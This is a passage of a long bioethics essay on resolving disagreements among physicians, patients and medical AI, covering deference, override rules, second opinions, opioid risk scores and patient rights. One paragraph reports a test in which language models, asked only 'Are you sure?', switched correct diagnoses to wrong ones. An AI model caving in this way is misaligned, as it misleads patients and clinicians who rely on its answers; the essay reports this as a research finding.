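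Pozzi and colleagues have two broader objections to deference. The first is that researchers often overstate how accurate medical AI is. This objection applies to particular systems and weakens as better ones arrive. The second, which would hold however accurate the system became, is that a good decision also depends on the patient's own account, attitudes to risk and the tacit knowledge that physicians build up over years.

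### The argument for keeping the power to override

Arguments for human oversight start from the premise that people need to control a decision if they are to answer for it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about automated weapons, and Pozzi and colleagues find the same idea in guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, under which clinicians should be able to override AI. They accept that giving clinicians the final say can stop some of the software's errors, keeps decisions fast, and may make patients more willing to accept AI.

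Critics complain that guidance allowing clinicians to override an AI system "when necessary" doesn't say when that is, so a physician who simply dislikes algorithms could override a reliable one. They add that a choice between following and dismissing the output hides intermediate options, such as a shorter course of a drug. As a warning, they cite an accident on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They concede that the accident had nothing to do with medicine and that comparable cases involving medical AI are poorly documented.

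The complaint is fair, but it partly misses the purpose of oversight. The power to override determines who acts, whereas a duty to defer concerns what that person should believe, so Dr. Parker could hold the power and still be right to follow PE-TER on most days. Some versions of human control also include a rule for when to override. In one that Pozzi and colleagues discuss, a person should override the system if its output fails to reflect the moral reasons of the people it affects, including their values. Under that rule, Dr. Parker would have a reason to override PE-TER if its output did not account for the patient's fear of bleeding.

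### The argument for asking another physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, compare an AI system's opinion with a second opinion from a physician. Two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons, either may persuade the other, and they share responsibility for the result. An AI system's opinion is too accurate to ignore, but the system cannot give reasons in this sense or respond to them. Some software can show which features of a case most influenced its output, but Kempt and Nagel argue that the physician still has to interpret those features, and brings assumptions to the task. Letting the physician adjust the settings until the output looked sensible would not help either, because the system would then no longer be a check on the physician.

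Kempt and Nagel propose a rule of disagreement. The physician makes a diagnosis first, and if the AI agrees, nothing more needs to happen. If the AI contradicts it, another physician must give a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel support the rule with a thought experiment. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague writes down a different diagnosis but dies before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the first physician may not simply adopt this diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems a good reason to consult someone else, but the colleague's diagnosis is still good evidence, and it would be reckless to ignore it.

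Some conflicts can be resolved without consulting a colleague because one side has made an obvious mistake. The physician may have copied the wrong treatment history from the file, or the software may have misread an image. On a refined version of this position, a disagreement with an AI is meaningful only if the physician can see how the system might reasonably have reached its answer. The physician may still reject that answer and go ahead, but must give a reason.

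A simple model shows how effective the rule could be. Suppose that a diagnostic question has a yes or no answer, that physicians and the AI are each wrong 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The first physician and the AI will disagree in 18% of cases, and only those cases need a second physician. In another 1% of cases, both are wrong and agree, so the error goes unnoticed. If the second physician settles each disagreement, 10% of those decisions will be wrong, adding errors in 1.8% of all cases. The total error rate is 2.8%, compared with 10% for one physician or the AI alone. With the other assumptions unchanged, always following the AI would produce fewer errors than the rule only if the AI's error rate were below about 1.2%.

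If the second physician tends to make the same mistakes as the first, much of this benefit disappears. If the two always agree, every dispute is decided against the AI and the error rate returns to 10%. So the second physician should ideally examine the case without knowing who concluded what. It also matters that the first physician reaches a diagnosis independently of the AI. Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short summary of their proposal, that physicians might look at the AI's answer first and then work backwards to a diagnosis that fits it. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has committed to an answer, and an appeal to professional ethics.

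Pozzi and colleagues note that the rule requires a justification only when the physician and the AI disagree, though the two can also agree and both be wrong. They cite Rosenbacke and colleagues, who call this "false confirmation" and warn that it can strengthen a physician's belief in a mistaken decision. In the simple model, which assumes independent errors, false confirmation accounts for only 1% of cases, but the figure would be higher if the physician and the AI tended to err on the same cases.

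Strictly speaking, the rule does not apply to Dr. Parker, because it covers conflicting diagnoses and she and PE-TER agree on the diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues extend it to disagreements about treatment and raise three objections. A colleague might propose a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots, adding to the confusion. Even if the two physicians agreed, their disagreement with PE-TER would remain. And treatment for an embolism works only if it starts promptly, so waiting for a second opinion could harm the patient. This last objection would be strong if the patient were collapsing, but there is probably time to telephone a colleague about a stable patient with a small clot, whom Dr. Parker plans to watch anyway.

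### Can an AI be an epistemic authority?

The argument for deference is strongest if the system is an epistemic authority in the sense that Pozzi and colleagues take from the philosopher Arnon Keren. On his account, an authority's word gives others a reason to believe something and a "preemptive reason for disregarding other relevant evidence" they may have. If PE-TER were an authority of this kind, Dr. Parker should disregard what she knows about the patient rather than weigh it alongside the system's advice.

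*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out a "track-record" argument for always deferring to the AI. The argument goes back to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If a source is reliably better than you are, mixing your own judgement into its answers will make them worse on average. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and a physician 80% of the time, with independent errors. They will disagree in 23% of cases, and the system will be right in 83% of those. A physician who cannot tell which disagreements the system has got wrong should therefore side with it every time.

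But the physician is right in the other 17%. If she can recognise even some of these cases, for example because she knows that the sensor was loose or that the patient stopped taking a drug yesterday, she can do better than by always deferring. And a system that is only as accurate as the physician, such as PE-TER, is right in just half of their disagreements, so its record gives her no reason to defer.

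Lange accepts that some AI systems could qualify as authorities. On the definition he favours, an authority must be much better placed than the user to know about a subject and able to help the user gain knowledge of it, but it doesn't need beliefs or intentions. However, he denies that an AI system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Human authorities can be wrong too, but they often hesitate or contradict themselves, which gives others a chance to notice the error. An AI system's confident output lacks these signs, and users may assume that the system has already taken into account everything they know. If the system gives no explanation, a physician who drops her own reasoning has no other reasoning to replace it with.

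He proposes instead that users defer by default to a system of proven superiority, unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's output is one reason to weigh along with others. In practice it looks more like deference with exceptions, since a user who finds that none of the four conditions applies will defer. That may be an advantage, because a physician can check four conditions much faster than she can reweigh all the evidence. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this kind of deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

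Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, deny that medical AI can be an authority as long as medicine keeps its present aims. They follow the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who holds that physicians have authority because they know how to use a good method of inquiry, and that the authority ultimately belongs to the method. Physicians use medicine's method to look for causes and general laws, while machine learning finds correlations in a particular set of data. An AI system can therefore at best establish what is the case, whereas medicine also aims to explain why. Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that AI should remain one of the physician's tools.

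The bioethicist Alex John London had already argued that if medicine accepts drugs because they work, it seems odd to reject an algorithm for being as poorly understood. Physicians prescribed aspirin for a long time with only a rudimentary idea of how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine treats such gaps as problems and keeps trying to close them, for instance with randomised trials. Someone who accepts a thing merely because it works has a practical reason to use it, which is different from a reason to think it true.

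This reply only partly succeeds. A randomised trial can show that lithium helps without showing how, and a trial of an AI system could also show that patients do better when physicians follow it. But the difference between correlation and cause matters a great deal in Dr. Parker's case. Although a dependable correlation between the scan and the disease may be enough for a diagnosis, a treatment recommendation is a claim about the drug's effects. PE-TER bases its advice on similar patients who did best on the full dose. If physicians had tended to withhold the drug from the frailest patients, those patients would have done worse for other reasons, making the full dose look better than it is. Dr. Parker would need to know whether the comparison allowed for this.

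The two papers from 2025 have similar practical implications. Under both, physicians should keep using their own knowledge alongside the system's output. The papers differ most over narrow, well-tested systems that outperform physicians and show no sign of trouble. Lange would tell a physician to defer to such a system, while Kerasidou and Kerasidou would still call it a tool. Regulators and health bodies have already made decisions about such systems. Bjerring and Busch mention a device that the FDA approved in 2018 to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician's interpretation, and Kerasidou and Kerasidou mention a skin cancer system that a UK health institute approved for uses that include working autonomously.

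### Reliability without an explanation

London's examples belong to a wider dispute over whether physicians need to understand a system before relying on it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that physicians can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how it works, if there are good indications from outside the algorithm that it is reliable. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly argues that rigorous validation of a model can supply part of the explainability that patients and physicians need.

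On the other side, Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, argues that a physician's authority depends on being able to give reasons. Medical statistics describe groups, and a physician has to judge how far they apply to one person, who may be an exception. Expertise enables the physician to give advice, but Funer holds that the advice is legitimate only if the patient can ask for the reasoning behind it. A physician who passes on the output of a black box cannot explain that reasoning. Funer accepts that accuracy alone is often sufficient, but thinks that some medical decisions, and perhaps most, also require transparency.

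Pozzi and colleagues cite doubts about whether explanations of an AI's output improve users' understanding, and signs that they can make the output seem better justified than it is. An explanation that only sounds plausible could leave Dr. Parker worse off than having no explanation.

Reliability figures are also limited because they are averages. A track record can be made more specific, so Kempt and Nagel overstate the problem when they object that a good record is a general argument that cannot settle a particular dispute. Dr. Parker would learn little from PE-TER's overall accuracy, but much more from how often it was right when physicians disagreed with it about patients who had bled before. After five years of use, the hospital might have enough cases to estimate this, although it would see only the results of the treatments that patients received. Such a record would help her decide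 how much weight to give the system, but it would not give her an explanation to offer the patient.

### Making use of the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues think that deference, overruling and the second opinion share four mistaken assumptions: that physicians should always resolve a disagreement with an AI, that epistemic authority, whether the machine's or a human's, should decide it, that agreement is unproblematic, and that physician and AI are opponents when they disagree. If the two track different indicators, they may have complementary views of the same patient, and neither need be wrong.

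Their own proposal is to find out where the disagreement comes from before responding to it. The physician and the AI may be using different evidence. PE-TER's recommendation might be based mostly on the CT scan, while Dr. Parker can see how the patient is coping. They may also weigh the same evidence differently or compare the risks with different baselines. Or the disagreement may be about values. Both recommendations could be meant to avoid risk, one the risk of a worse embolism and the other the risk of a bleed.

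The physician therefore has options besides obeying or dismissing the system. She can reconsider or partly revise her belief, look for more evidence or repeat a test. She can also postpone treatment, adjust a dose, choose another treatment or refer the patient to a different specialist. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that PE-TER's advice might lead Dr. Parker to choose a short course of anticoagulant, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. She would then have neither overruled PE-TER nor deferred to it. They also think she acquires a duty to be transparent with the patient, including about the embolism that both she and PE-TER recognise.

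The advice to look for the source of a disagreement is sound, and following it would quickly reveal whether PE-TER knew about the earlier bleeding. The advice to compromise needs more caution. Averaging two probability estimates can be reasonable, but a compromise between two treatments may be worse than either. If one party believes a patient has a dangerous clot and the other believes the patient is bleeding internally, half a dose of anticoagulant could fail to control the clot and still make the bleeding worse. A short course makes sense for Dr. Parker only if there is independent reason to think it suits patients like hers.

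### When time is short

Pozzi and colleagues object to the second-opinion rule because it takes time, but many of their own suggestions take time too. They do not rank these suggestions or say when a physician should stop deliberating. They reject any standard protocol because disagreements have too many sources and both parties may be wrong, or right for different reasons. Even if a physician never decides who is right, she has to decide about treatment, because at any moment the patient either is or is not receiving the drug. If Dr. Parker suspends treatment while she thinks, she is already carrying out her own plan. The paper's suggestions therefore do not tell a physician what to do in an emergency.

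The other positions are quicker but incomplete. Deference gives an immediate answer only if the system is known to be superior. Letting the physician override the system also allows an immediate decision but does not help the physician make it. Kempt and Nagel's rule assumes that a second expert is available. Where no doctor is available, they accept that the need for care can outweigh their concerns and that laypeople could use a diagnostic system on their own. They do not discuss a physician who is alone at night with a few minutes to decide.

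Lange's four conditions come closest to a usable test. Dr. Parker has no sign that PE-TER is working outside its area or has been making repeated errors. But she is about as reliable as PE-TER, and PE-TER plausibly did not account for the patient's fear, so she has no duty to defer. The test doesn't cover what she should do instead. Judging from the case, she could check whether PE-TER had the bleeding history, then explain both recommendations to the patient, who is able to take part in the decision.

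If the same patient were collapsing and could not speak, Dr. Parker could no longer consider the patient stable, nobody could discuss the options with the patient, and delay would be more dangerous. A hospital could prepare for such cases by deciding in advance in which emergencies staff should start the treatment a system recommends unless they see a specific reason not to, and in which they should follow the physician's plan until someone has checked. Pozzi and colleagues advise against this kind of protocol, but it could still include their question about what information each side has that the other lacks.

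### Who is responsible afterwards

Any option a physician chooses may turn out badly. Kempt and Nagel hold that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, because it behaves but does not act for reasons. If a physician could escape responsibility by pointing to the system's accuracy, nobody would be responsible for a mistaken diagnosis. Their rule avoids this by requiring two physicians to support the final diagnosis when the AI disagrees.

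Kempt and Nagel also consider the opposing argument that regulators could certify accurate systems much as they approve drugs, and that society already tolerates drug side effects and has rules for compensating people who suffer them. On this view, a physician who reasonably follows a certified system that turns out to be wrong bears somewhat less responsibility. Kempt and Nagel reply that accuracy can decide a disagreement in favour of one side but cannot resolve it, because resolving it requires reasons.

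Distinguishing responsibility from blame resolves part of the dispute. A physician can be responsible for a decision, meaning that she has to explain it and deal with its consequences, without deserving blame for it. Suppose Dr. Parker gives the full dose after checking that PE-TER had accounted for the bleeding history and discussing the risk with the patient, who then bleeds. She is still responsible, but it is hard to see what she did wrong. If she had given the drug only because the system recommended it, she would deserve some blame, even if the dose was right. The hospital that chose the system and the company that built it may also bear some responsibility, especially if a physician could not have detected the error, though legal liability is a separate question.

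The same standard should apply to an override. Dr. Parker can defend close monitoring, even if the clot later grows, by pointing to the clot's small size, the earlier bleeding and what the patient told her, but not by saying only that she distrusts computers. If hospitals ask physicians for a justification only when they override a system, agreeing with it will be the safest choice for their careers. Pozzi and colleagues see no good reason to treat agreement and disagreement differently when nobody yet knows who is right. A hospital could correct this by asking physicians to record a brief reason in both cases.

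## Arguments about the patient's standing in the dispute

In the case of Dr. Parker and PE-TER, the patient gave a medical history and expressed a fear of bleeding, and the physician decided how much weight to give them. But the patient can also disagree with a monitor, a physician or both. The patient's statements are then evidence about the body, which a physician can weigh along with other evidence. They are also evidence of what the patient feels and wants, which the patient normally knows better than anyone else.

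### What a patient can be wrong about

First-person authority is the special standing people have when they report their own sensations and feelings. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1984 that listeners presume speakers are right about their own beliefs, hopes and intentions, but not about other people's. Pain is the clearest medical case, because to feel pain is to be in pain. A scan can show that nothing is pressing on a nerve in someone's back, but it cannot show that the back does not hurt. A heart rhythm, however, can be abnormal without the patient feeling it, as when Buchholz felt fine while her heart was fibrillating.

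First-person authority covers less than patients sometimes assume. "My chest hurts because I pulled a muscle" combines a report that is hard to correct with a guess that an ECG might refute. The authority also doesn't extend to events that patients cannot observe, such as a seizure during which they lose awareness or a pause in breathing while they sleep. Patients who say they had no seizures last week are inferring it from what they remember, and a monitor's recording or a relative's account may be more accurate. Patients can also misremember what they felt. A person may know exactly how much a knee hurts now but be wrong about how much it hurt on an average day last month.

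First-person authority also protects a patient only against the charge of being mistaken. A physician who doubts a patient asking for opioids usually suspects a lie rather than a misperception of the pain. People who know their own pain well can still lie about it, so the dispute depends on whether the physician has good reason to believe the patient.

### Testimonial injustice

One way such judgements go wrong is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker called testimonial injustice. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* recounts her example of a white police officer who stops a Black driver and asks whether the car is his. The driver truthfully says yes, and the officer disbelieves him because of racial prejudice. Fricker argues that, besides causing practical harm, the officer wrongs the driver as someone who knows something and can tell others.

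Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that negative stereotypes and the way health services work make ill people especially vulnerable to epistemic injustice. According to *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare*, the stereotypes portray patients as confused, overemotional or too anxious to be reliable. Prejudices about gender and race can add to these stereotypes. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, cites research showing that people often underestimate women's pain, and that Black patients often receive too little treatment because of false beliefs about how much pain they can endure.

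How often clinicians unfairly dismiss patients' accounts is disputed. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen, 2025) criticises the field, and one of its main criticisms is the lack of adequate empirical evidence. In *A reply to “Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare”* (2026), Byrne, Carel and colleagues sympathise with some of these concerns but defend the research. Interview studies offer some evidence that such dismissal happens. In *Testimonial Injustice and Its Harms in Hemodialysis Patients in Japan*, people on long-term dialysis described staff who saw them as complaining or selfish and dismissed their accounts. Such interviews show how patients experienced their care, but they are weaker evidence of what the staff were thinking.

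### How an opioid risk score works

Pozzi's main example is software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. It analyses prescription records instead of measurements of the body, so it is not a monitor in the usual sense, but its scores can contradict what a patient says in the same way. The journalist Maia Szalavitz reported the case of Kathryn, a young woman who took oral opioids for severe abdominal pain from endometriosis. In July 2020 a hospital gave her opioids for an attack of pain, then discharged her a few days later while she was still unwell. She was told the reason was "how high some risk scores are in your chart". Her gynaecologist stopped treating her, and pharmacies refused to serve her. Kathryn knew she had never misused drugs, but she could not get the score changed.

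US states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product, calculates risk scores from these records in more than 20 states. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method the company published in September 2023. The inputs include the patient's total opioid dose over various periods, the number of prescriptions above a high daily dose, and how many different prescribers and pharmacies the patient has used. The developers compared more than 5,000 people who had died of accidental overdoses with 500,000 people who had received controlled drugs but had not died of an overdose.

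The model is a logistic regression, in which each input multiplies the odds of the outcome by a factor that depends on its value. If each additional prescriber multiplied the odds by 1.2, an invented figure, six more would roughly triple them. The calculation is the same whether the patient is collecting extra pills, sees several specialists for a complicated illness or has sick pets. Kathryn believed that strong medicines for her pets explained her score.

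Bamboo Health reported a precision of 0.75 for NarxCare, meaning that three in four of the people it flagged had the outcome. Wang and colleagues built models from the published description, using Californian prescription records and a national database of insurance claims. The precision of these models was between 0.01 and 0.32. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to predict different outcomes, such as starting treatment for opioid addiction. They could not determine whether the gap came from those differences, from undisclosed inputs or from a flaw in the company's test, and they do not claim that NarxCare's scores are wrong.

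Precision also depends on the proportion of overdose deaths in the test data. If Bamboo Health used a sample with one death for every 100 other patients, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 300 to reach a precision of 0.75. In a population where one in 1,000 patients will die of an overdose, the same flag would be right about 23% of the time.

### Does the score discredit the patient?

People who cannot check a statement often look for signs that the speaker is trustworthy. Fricker calls these signs markers of trustworthiness, and her example of a bad one is being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. Physicians need such markers much more for chronic pain, which they know about mainly from what the patient tells them, than for a broken bone that shows on an X-ray. Pozzi argues that physicians now use opioid risk scores as such markers, and that a high score therefore makes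 them believe the patient less. She cites a study in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying records, except for acute conditions they could verify.

Pozzi gives several reasons why this is unjustified. She argues, much as Funer does about medical statistics, that a score describes a group and may not fit the individual. Some of the inputs she lists, such as criminal history, count against people whom the police already watch more closely. Colleagues can notice and correct one prejudiced physician, but a score can affect a patient's treatment wherever the patient goes. Pozzi calls the result a "contestability vacuum" because the patient has no effective way to challenge an error.

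Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, argues that the software changes what "high risk" means, since patients and physicians cannot see or amend the definition behind it. The software can also discourage conversation, and patients who do not know about a score cannot offer an explanation for it. One physician told researchers that checking the database was "a cat and mouse thing", kept secret as far as possible.

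Parts of this case have weakened. Pozzi, citing the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, lists the distance patients travel and any history of sexual abuse among the score's inputs, and argues that the latter raises women's scores in particular. Neither is among the inputs that Wang and colleagues took from the company's later document. If that document is complete, the objection about abuse no longer applies, but counting prescribers still penalises people with complicated illnesses.

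Hummel (2026) argues more generally in *Privilege Under Review* that testimonial injustice, on Fricker's account, requires prejudice, which critics of medical AI tend to assume without demonstrating. A physician who trusts a score too much because it comes from a computer shows automation bias, which is a mistake but not a prejudice against the patient. It can also be right to give someone's statement less weight if good evidence contradicts it. Pozzi accepts this, saying that physicians need not take everything patients say at face value.

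Kathryn's doctors may have believed her. In Pozzi's account, a physician who prescribes to flagged patients risks being labelled an overprescriber and could lose their licence. A physician might therefore refuse to prescribe out of self-protection, even if they think the patient is honest. That would still be unfair to the patient, but giving the physician more accurate beliefs about her would not fix it.

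Whether a risk score should reduce a patient's credibility also depends on which statement is in doubt. Kathryn said that she was in severe pain and that she had never misused opioids. An accurate score has some bearing on the second statement, because people who misuse drugs often deny it too. It has very little bearing on the first, because people with an opioid addiction also have endometriosis and broken bones. A high score is therefore a poor reason to conclude that someone is not in pain. It may be a reason to choose a different drug, prescribe a smaller quantity or arrange closer follow-up, and a physician can do any of these without accusing the patient of lying.

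### Could a score correct prejudice?

Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, replies that almost all of Pozzi's criticisms apply equally to human judgement. Physicians disbelieved women and Black patients long before risk scores existed, and nobody can inspect a physician's mind to find out why. A well-designed system could be open to inspection, treat similar patients consistently and ignore characteristics that should not matter. Testers could enter the same record twice, changing only the patient's race, to see whether the score changed, which they cannot do with a physician who remembers the first patient. A low score might also help a patient whom a prejudiced physician would otherwise have refused.

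Burns's argument applies to what he calls rigorous systems, which people can question at least as fully as they could reasonably expect to question a person doing the same job. He concedes that current opioid scores may not meet this standard. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce NarxCare's performance from its published description, which suggests he was right to concede this.

Pozzi (2023), in *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, responds to critics who say that she idealises ordinary medical practice. The fairest comparison is between the same physicians with and without a score, but neither Burns nor Pozzi has data on how often physicians wrongly refuse pain relief in either case. Still, the consistency that Burns praises is a drawback when a score is wrong. Kathryn could have looked for a second physician with different prejudices, but that physician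 would have seen the same score. A score that stays with a patient from one physician to the next should therefore meet a higher standard than one physician's hunch, and should come with a way to correct the record.

Hummel thinks some epistemic injustice might be tolerable if a system improved care enough overall. That defence needs evidence of better care, but Pozzi reports that Oliva found opioid scoring was judged successful if prescriptions fell, with no check on whether patients' pain or quality of life changed.

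### Values the patient does not share

Counting fewer prescriptions as success is a value judgement, and a patient in pain may reject it. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem in 2019 about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. She argued that the ranking reflected the aim of prolonging life, which is not every patient's priority. If a system's values are fixed and hidden, she wrote, medicine could move back towards paternalism, in which other people decide what is good for the patient.

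Suppose one treatment gives an average of 30 months of life with severe side effects, and another gives 24 months with mild ones. A system that ranks treatments by survival will rank the first higher. A patient who considers a month with severe side effects worth 70% of a month with mild ones would value the first treatment at 21 months with mild side effects, and so prefer the second. The system has made no factual error, and more survival data would not change its ranking.

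McDougall's solution was "value-flexible" AI, which would adjust its ranking to each patient's priorities. Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, replied that she had confused advice with decision-making, since a patient given a ranked list is still free to choose the second item. He is right that the patient still decides, but the patient can only use that freedom if someone explains what the ranking measures. A physician who just calls the top item "the best treatment" unknowingly passes on the priorities built into the ranking.

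*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 67 studies of AI that measures or predicts what patients want. Most of the applications were theoretical or early prototypes, and few helped patients think about their own priorities. Predictions based on a patient's records can also mislead, because someone who accepted every treatment at 60 may want something different at 80. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that a predicted preference should prompt a question to the patient, and should never replace the answer of a patient who can speak.

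### Contesting the AI and refusing it

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed two rights that would give patients more power in such disputes. One is a right to contest an AI diagnosis. Patients would need to know what data the system used about them, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the system and health professionals divided the work. They would not need a full explanation of the model's internal workings. This right could have helped Kathryn, because if she had known that the score counted prescribers, she could have pointed to the vet.

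One objection is that patients rarely get such information about their physicians, whose error rates and biases are mostly unknown. Ploug and Holm deny that they are setting a double standard. A patient can ask a physician for reasons and argue with the answer, which is harder with a score. In practice, information alone also achieves little. Kathryn already had a plausible explanation for her score, but nobody with the power to change it was obliged to listen. An effective right to contest would also need a person who must reply, a deadline and a way to amend the record.

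Challenging an AI system's result properly requires checking it against other evidence, and arguing with the system is a poor substitute. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test of ten language models on written medical cases. When the testers asked "Are you sure?" without adding any information, the models changed correct diagnoses to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. A patient who gets a chatbot to change its answer may therefore have shown only that its answers change easily when questioned.

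Ploug and Holm's other proposal is a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning altogether, which Bjerring and Busch also mention. Ploug and Holm give three reasons for it: patients may rely on a physician to help them form and act on their own preferences, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and a patient may reasonably worry about what widespread medical AI will do to society. The last reason is unusual because it would entitle patients to refuse a system even if it were certain to help them.

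A patient who refuses a more accurate AI system may get a worse diagnosis. Since competent patients are already allowed to refuse effective treatments, this risk is a reason to warn them rather than overrule them. Cost is a stronger objection to letting patients refuse. A hospital that uses AI to read every scan may have to keep extra radiologists for the few patients who opt out, which takes resources from everyone else. A right to a fully human alternative for every test could therefore be expensive, although a right to switch off one's own watch costs other people almost nothing.

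A right to refuse is also of little use when the system exists to check on the patient. If people could opt out of opioid scoring, those who misuse opioids would have the strongest reason to do so, and physicians might begin to treat opting out as suspicious. An honest patient who objected on principle would then lose credibility by opting out. For such systems, a workable way to contest errors would protect patients better.

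### Three-sided models

Other writers try to assign roles before a dispute begins by treating patient, clinician and AI as three parties to one encounter. *Reimagining Healthcare Teams* (James, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a brief for AHRQ, extends principles for human healthcare teams, including shared goals, clear roles and mutual trust, to a team with an AI member. In one example, a clinician recommends a wearable device to assess a patient's risk of falling. The patient wears it, the software sends daily summaries and reports any fall, and the clinician uses the results to plan care.

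The framework by Di Palma and colleagues, published in October 2026, turns such roles into five requirements for a consultation. The clinician should tell the patient how the AI influenced the recommendation, check its output independently, ask directly what the patient wants, and connect any remaining uncertainty to a follow-up plan. The fifth requirement is that everyone should know what each party, including the hospital that chose the system, is responsible for. The framework draws on 21 sources, all coded by one author, and nobody has yet tested it with patients.

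A third proposal, in *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026), is to make the AI a mediator. The paper's example is Alex, a fictional 16-year-old who has chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure but feels well. His clinician prescribes a strict low-salt diet, and Alex and his parent agree to it. At school he eats what his friends eat, and the family plays down these lapses. His parent consults a chatbot, but its meal plans don't suit the family's budget or tastes. The proposed mediator would let Alex record meals and difficult situations with little effort, then show a summary to him, his parent and his clinician before the next visit. It could also project his blood pressure under different diets.

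| Model | Patient | Clinician | AI | If disagreement persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHRQ | Describes the problem and personal values, uses the device, reports changes | Defines roles, combines all the evidence, diagnoses | Performs a set task and sends results | No procedure |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Contributes experience, goals, tolerance of risk and practical limits | Checks the output and takes responsibility for the recommendation | Organises data, estimates outcomes, ranks options | Identify what the dispute is about and respond to that |
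| Chung and colleagues | Keeps control over their own care | Keeps authority over the decision | Points out gaps and conflicting priorities | Left open |

The AHRQ brief tells clinicians to trust that patients are experts on their experiences, circumstances and values. It makes clinicians responsible for bringing the team's goals together around those values, but does not explain what to do if that fails. Chung and colleagues give the clinician "decision authority" and the patient "agency", which works only while the two want compatible things. If Alex understands the projections and still refuses the diet, his agency conflicts with the clinician's authority. Chung and colleagues also list what should happen when an AI's suggestions conflict with a clinician's advice as a question for future research. Shared CAIRE, a British project on AI in consultations, found that both clinicians and actors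 playing patients worried about such conflicts.

Di Palma and colleagues offer the most useful guidance here. Like Pozzi and colleagues, they recommend first looking for the source of a disagreement between an AI and a clinician. If the patient still objects, the clinician should find out whether the objection concerns facts, values, the use of personal data, distrust of automation or the lack of an alternative without AI. Ms. Hopkins, the woman in AHRQ's teaching case who distrusts her watch's alerts, might accept an ECG patch that a technician reads. But if she does not want to know about a rhythm problem she cannot feel, a better device will not resolve her objection. Di Palma and colleagues do not say who should decide a factual dispute that remains after these checks.

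Some philosophers doubt that AI should count as a third party. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, argues that care requires someone who can answer for how they interpreted a patient's needs, and that software cannot. He is writing about software that talks to patients in place of staff, but his argument also applies to calling AI part of the care "team", because a team member who makes a mistake can apologise, explain and do better next time. Onder and Ilkilic (2026), in *Can health technologies be “care optimizers”?*, agree that technologies lack moral agency, but think that calling them mere tools hides how they influence which evidence seems important and who seems credible. Kathryn's case supports both views, since the score changed how her doctors treated her but could not answer for the result.

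If the software that estimates Alex's blood pressure also mediated a disagreement about that estimate, it would be a party to the dispute. It would be safer to separate the two functions, or at least to let the patient and clinician see the raw measurements.

### Experience, values and diagnosis

Most of these proposals assume that the patient has authority over experience and values, and the clinician over the diagnosis. This division is easy to apply to high blood pressure, which people usually cannot feel, but harder to apply to conditions that consist partly of feelings.

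Dividing authority between patient and physician works fairly well for pain. The patient is the authority on whether it hurts, and the physician on whether a damaged disc is the cause. But with some chronic pain there is no damage to find, and the patient's report is most of the evidence for the diagnosis. That still doesn't make the patient the authority on whether an opioid would help. A monitor's estimate of pain from bodily signals is weak grounds for overruling a sincere report, especially if developers trained the monitor on patients' own ratings.

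The word "fatigue" causes confusion because it can mean a feeling of exhaustion or a decline in performance. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. The volunteers' test performance kept getting worse, but their ratings of their own sleepiness rose only slightly after the first days. A sleep-deprived driver may therefore feel alert, as he reports, and still be unfit to drive. Conversely, a patient may be exhausted despite a normal blood test and a good "recovery" score on a watch. Physicians diagnose chronic fatigue syndrome largely from what patients report, so in that condition, as in chronic pain, a clinician who rejects the report has little else to go on.

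The distinction is hardest to apply to mood. A person in a manic episode may sincerely say that they have never felt better, and be right about the feeling, while their family can see that they are ill. Mood disorders can also change what people value. If a severely depressed patient refuses treatment because nothing seems worth doing, the refusal may express a settled view of life or a symptom that treatment would remove. The patient's authority over values therefore depends on their ability to make the decision, which a clinician may have to assess. It would be unfair to assume that a patient lacks this ability just because they have a psychiatric diagnosis.

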